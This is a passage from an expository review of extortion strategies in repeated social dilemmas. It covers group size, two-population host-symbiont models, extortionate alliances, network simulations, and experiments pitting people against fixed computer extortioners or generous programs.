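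In small groups, the co-players of a fixed extortioner, pTFT player or generous player tended to become cooperative, while those of a fixed ALLD or ALLC player often became selfish. pTFT was the most successful fixed strategy. All five fixed strategies earned less as the group grew. In groups of eight, the co-players' choices hardly depended on the fixed player's strategy, except that ALLC's co-players favoured ALLD, as they did at every group size.

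The table shows why this influence fades. It gives the change in payoff for one adapting player who switches from defecting to contributing while all the other adapting players defect.

| Group size | Fixed player is ALLD | Fixed player is an extortioner (s = 0.8) | Fixed player is pTFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | −0.33 | −0.07 | 0 |
| 4 | −0.50 | −0.37 | −0.33 |
| 8 | −0.75 | −0.72 | −0.71 |

In a group of three, a fixed extortioner offsets most of what the contributor would lose beside a fixed defector. In a group of eight, it offsets almost none of that loss, because it responds to the average of seven co-players and its own contributions are split eight ways.

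Even in a group of three, the switch brings no gain unless another player reciprocates. If the third member is a pTFT player, someone who always contributes earns 0.73 beside a fixed extortioner but nothing beside a fixed defector. The extortioner therefore depends on its other co-players to reciprocate, whereas in a pair it needs no such help. A pTFT player encourages contributions slightly more than an extortioner does, which helps explain why pTFT was the more successful fixed strategy.

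### Two populations that adapt at different speeds

Extortioners can also avoid playing one another if they belong to one population and their partners to another, as with hosts and the microorganisms that live in them. A player's species then works like the visible tag discussed earlier, except that nobody can fake it. Hilbe and colleagues studied this possibility in 2013 for the two-player game.

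Separating hosts and symbionts into two populations is not enough to sustain extortion. Extortionate hosts make cooperation profitable for their symbionts, but once the symbionts cooperate, hosts gain even more by defecting. If hosts switch to defection as quickly as symbionts learn to cooperate, the symbionts stop cooperating and extortion disappears.

Hilbe and colleagues simulated 40 hosts, each with its own 20 symbionts. In every game, a cooperator lost 1 point and its partner gained 3, so each player gained 2 when both cooperated. All players began as unconditional cooperators and could evolve any memory-one strategy through small mutations. When both species evolved at the same speed, both moved towards unconditional defection (ALLD).

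When symbionts evolved 200 times as fast, they gained at first by cooperating less. Hosts later evolved extortion, which forced the symbionts to cooperate again. The hosts ended up with more than 2 per round and the symbionts with almost nothing, a ratio of more than ten to one. For comparison, a host with χ = 10 would earn 2.58 from a symbiont that always cooperated, and the symbiont would earn 0.26.

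Biologists call this advantage of the slower species the Red King effect. It arises here because fast-evolving symbionts can stop cooperating with a defecting host before that host's strategy has spread far. Extortion therefore persists without being the best reply to the symbionts' current behaviour, so it is not stable in the sense of a Nash equilibrium. Hilbe and colleagues illustrated the effect with one typical run at each speed, which does not show how large the difference in speed has to be.

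The result probably depends on the hosts in this model playing each symbiont separately. If a host and its 20 symbionts instead shared a single public goods game with r = 2 and c = 1, a lone symbiont that began to contribute would lose 0.905 per round. Even if the host used pTFT, its response would return less than 0.005 to that symbiont. The host could still wait because it adapts slowly, but its symbionts would have little reason to start contributing.

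### Extortionate alliances

Players can regain influence in a large group by forming an alliance. If k of the n players agree to use the same extortionate strategy, with slope s, Hilbe and colleagues show that the average payoff of the outsiders is s_A times that of the allies, where

s_A = [(n − 1)s − (k − 1)]/(n − k)

The alliance's extortion factor is 1/s_A, which can be far higher than that of any single member.

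| Allies in a group of eight | Highest extortion factor at r = 2 |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2.33 |
| 2 | 3 |
| 3 | 5 |
| 4 or more | no limit |

In general the limit disappears once allies make up a share (r − 1)/r of the group. If the allies never contribute and the outsiders always do, each outsider earns rc(n − k)/n − c, which is zero when k/n equals (r − 1)/r. Below this share, the outsiders still gain from one another's contributions, and the allies cannot prevent it. Above it, the outsiders would lose money, so the allies can contribute just enough to leave them with as small a gain as they like.

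In a two-player game, one player is half of the group, which always exceeds this share because r is below 2. The exact threshold is specific to the public goods game. In the volunteer's dilemma, with benefit b and cost c, even an alliance of all but one player cannot achieve an extortion factor above b/(b − c).

Players can enforce a payoff ratio without getting anyone to cooperate. Suppose five players in a group of eight each have a slope of 0.576, or an individual χ of about 1.74. Together they enforce an extortion factor of 100 on the other three. If the outsiders always contribute, each ally earns 0.80 and each outsider 0.008. The outsiders do best as a group by contributing, but one of them could earn 0.67 by defecting while the other two continued to contribute.

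The allies also have an incentive to defect, since one who switched to ALLD would earn 0.94 instead of 0.80 for as long as the outsiders kept contributing. Hilbe and colleagues also proved that allies with different slopes cannot jointly enforce a linear relation between the two sides' average payoffs, so the allies would lose this ability if one ally's slope mutated.

The model therefore assumes the agreement that holds an alliance together. Evolution in a randomly mixed population does not produce this agreement, because players inherit or copy strategies individually and cannot hold others to a promise. The earlier theorem shows that a single remaining outsider has no reason to join an extortionate alliance with a positive effective slope, because the outsider earns more by contributing. Hilbe and colleagues left it to later research to determine how alliances form and whether evolution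 would favour them.

Their simulations also suggest that players who want high payoffs would often choose a generous alliance over an extortionate one. In groups of seven with r = 3, they matched alliances of various sizes with outsiders who used random memory-one strategies, and averaged the results over 500 groups. Extortionate alliances had the largest advantage over outsiders, but generous alliances earned more in absolute terms if they were large enough. Generous alliances avoided long rounds of retaliation, which lowered the payoffs of both allies and outsiders.

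### Extortion on networks

On a network, players interact only with their neighbours, so a successful extortioner does not necessarily meet more extortioners. Attila Szolnoki and Matjaž Perc found in *Defection and extortion as unexpected catalysts of unconditional cooperation in structured populations* (2014) that the outcome depended on how players updated their strategies. Reviewing this research in *The evolutionary extortion game of multiple groups in hypernetworks* (2022), Shen, Gao and colleagues report that extortion can be stable in structured populations and can help unconditional cooperators survive.

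One updating rule is myopic best response, under which a player adopts whichever strategy would earn the most against its current neighbours. An example is the two-player game on a square lattice, where everyone has four neighbours, with r = 1.6 and extortioners with χ = 2. A player with two extortionate and two defecting neighbours would earn 0.27 in total by always cooperating and nothing by defecting. With these payoffs, having at least two extortioners as neighbours makes ALLC a better reply than ALLD or extortion, whichever of the three strategies the other two neighbours use.

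Imitators can make the opposite choice from myopic players, because they respond to their neighbours' success against others, while myopic players consider only their own games. For example, an extortioner with three cooperating neighbours and one defecting neighbour earns 2.00 in total. A cooperator next to it, whose other neighbours are one extortioner and two defectors, earns only 0.27 and may copy the extortioner, although cooperating is its best reply.

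The shape of the network also affects how well cooperators do. According to Shen and colleagues, an earlier study with an imitation rule found that cooperators quickly died out on a square lattice, even when defectors gained little from exploiting them. Cooperators did much better on scale-free networks, in which a few players have very many neighbours.

Shen and colleagues extended this work to networks of overlapping groups. They simulated 2,000 players, most of whom belonged to a few groups while some belonged to many. Cooperating lowered a player's payoff by 1 and raised the partner's by b. Equal numbers of players started as cooperators, defectors and extortioners, and players tended to imitate neighbours with higher total payoffs. After 22,000 generations, they measured how common each strategy was over the next 3,000 and averaged the results of 30 runs.

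With b = 2 and groups of three, all three strategies survived for χ = 2 and χ = 4, and defectors were the most common. With χ = 1.5, cooperators took over completely when b was at most 1.4 but became much rarer at higher values of b. Without extortioners, cooperation almost disappeared when b was below 2. Larger groups had fewer cooperators and more extortioners.

Shen and colleagues call extortion evolutionarily stable because it persisted alongside the other strategies, which is a weaker claim than saying extortioners can resist every rare mutant. Members of their groups play separate two-player games with one another rather than a public goods game, so an extortioner can reward each cooperative partner individually. The theorem about lone mutants depends on co-players sharing the reward, so the rise of extortion in larger groups cannot confirm it.

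### People facing a fixed extortioner

Experiments with people can test whether partners learn to cooperate with an extortioner. In *Extortion subdues human players but is finally punished in the prisoner’s dilemma*, Hilbe, Röhl and Milinski (2014) had 60 students each play 60 rounds against a computer program. The students did not know their opponent was a computer. *Evolutionary instability of selfish learning in repeated games*, which reanalyses the data, lists the payoffs as €0.30 each for mutual cooperation and €0.10 each for mutual defection. When only one player defected, the defector received €0.50 and the cooperator nothing.

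| Computer's strategy | Slope | Computer's average payoff per round |
|---|---|---|
| Strong extortion | 1/3 | €0.192 |
| Mild extortion | 2/3 | €0.208 |
| Mild generosity | 2/3 | €0.235 |
| Strong generosity | 1/3 | €0.237 |

The extortionate programs earned more than their human opponents, as the theory requires, but less than the generous programs did. A strong extortioner could have earned about €0.373 per round from a fully cooperative partner but earned only roughly half that. People cooperated in 34 percent of rounds against extortion and 68 percent against generosity, although programs with the same slope offered similar financial incentives. In the last ten rounds, a third of those facing extortion never cooperated.

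Against strong extortion, a student who cooperated ten percentage points less often earned about €0.011 less per round and reduced the program's earnings by €0.029. Hilbe and colleagues interpret this refusal to cooperate as a form of punishment. More than half of the participants said afterwards that a concern for equality had influenced their decisions.

Extortion did better in an experiment that gave people more time and information. In *Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2016) used the strong versions of both strategies and Axelrod's payoffs. They split 256 students equally among eight conditions. The games lasted about 60 or 500 rounds, and half of the students knew they were playing a computer.

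| Length | Told about the computer | Which strategy earned more |
|---|---|---|
| 60 rounds | No | Generosity |
| 60 rounds | Yes | No significant difference |
| 500 rounds | No | Generosity |
| 500 rounds | Yes | Extortion |

In the long games with informed players, extortion averaged 2.94 points per round and generosity 2.26. People cooperated about equally often with both, in 68 percent of rounds against extortion and 65 percent against generosity. Against extortion, their cooperation rate rose from 56 percent in the first 100 rounds to 76 percent in the last 100. It did not rise in any other extortion condition, and it fell in the long games with uninformed players. People seem to need both time to discover that cooperating earns them more and a reason not to see the opponent's behaviour as unfair.

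Even in these favourable conditions, extortion's average score over the whole game was slightly below the 3 points that two steady cooperators would earn. The average rose above 3 only later, reaching 3.13 in the last 60 rounds.

Extortion's higher payoff in the experiments does not imply an evolutionary advantage within a single population, although Wang and colleagues suggest that it would tend to give one. The programs could not change strategy, nobody copied them, and no extortioner played another. Both experiments test how a partner responds to a committed extortioner, so they bear on Press and Dyson's original prediction and on the case of two populations. Hilbe and colleagues make the same distinction about their own results, since extortion fails in evolving populations for a different reason.

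### People who can choose to extort

People may also extort others themselves. D'Arcangelo, Andreozzi and Faillo (2021), in *Human players manage to extort more than the mutual cooperation payoff*, studied this in a trust game with two unequal roles. If both players cooperate, each earns 4. The first player does best to cooperate if the second cooperates with a probability above one quarter. The second player never loses by defecting, and can earn more than 4 on average by defecting sometimes, but rarely enough that the first player still cooperates.

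Participants kept their roles but met a new partner in every round. In one version, the first player saw only the second player's previous move. In the other, the first player saw how often the second player had cooperated in all earlier rounds. This difference determines whether extortion can be part of a Nash equilibrium. A first player who sees a single defection cannot tell whether the second player defects occasionally or always, and so cannot punish only those who defect too much. A first player who sees the full record can, which gives the second player a reason to keep cooperating at an acceptable rate.

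The results followed this prediction. Ten of the 29 second players averaged more than 4 when the record was visible, compared with none of the 27 when it was not. In a variant where participants submitted their strategies in advance, the numbers were 17 of 29 and none of 27. Some second players tried to extort even without a visible record, but their partners cooperated less.

The equilibrium in the trust game differs from the one that protects harsh extortioners in a public goods game, where identical players settle into defection and nobody profits. In the trust game the roles are unequal, and the second player continues to receive the larger share. The experiment therefore supports the idea that extortion lasts when neither side can gain by changing its behaviour, but it does not test the group-size threshold. According to D'Arcangelo and colleagues, an earlier experiment by Lutz Becks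 and Manfred Milinski found that people used extortionate strategies in the ordinary Prisoner's Dilemma only if the player who earned more received an extra reward.

*Humans choose representatives who enforce cooperation in social dilemmas through extortion* (Milinski, Hilbe and colleagues, 2016) compared fifteen groups of six players with fifteen groups of 18. Each group played three games. In each game, every player received €40 and could pay into a common account over ten rounds. If the group's total reached €20 per player, everyone kept what they had left. Otherwise, they had a 90 percent chance of losing it.

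Players who paid less than €20 earned more than the others and tended to behave the same way in later games. Milinski and colleagues classed them as extortioners because the other members often made up for the missing money. Among the 15 groups of six, the other members covered the whole shortfall in 9 groups in each of the first two games and in 13 in the third. Among the groups of 18, they did so in only 5, 7 and 7 groups in the three games, and larger shortfalls were not significantly associated with larger extra payments.

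This agrees with the simulations in which a single player's influence fades as the group grows, but the incentives differ from those in a linear public goods game. A player with €20 left who expects the group to miss the target will keep only €2 on average, so it is worth paying up to €18 to close the gap. A linear public goods game has no threshold at which one person's contribution becomes decisive.

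Milinski and colleagues divided 15 further groups of 18 into six teams of three, each with a representative who decided for the team. After the first game, teams were more likely to re-elect representatives who had contributed less. Of the 42 selfish representatives re-elected during the experiment, 34 behaved selfishly again in the next game. Voters, as well as higher payoffs, therefore kept extortionate players in place. Over all three games, the representatives contributed a smaller share of the target than the groups of six who played for themselves.
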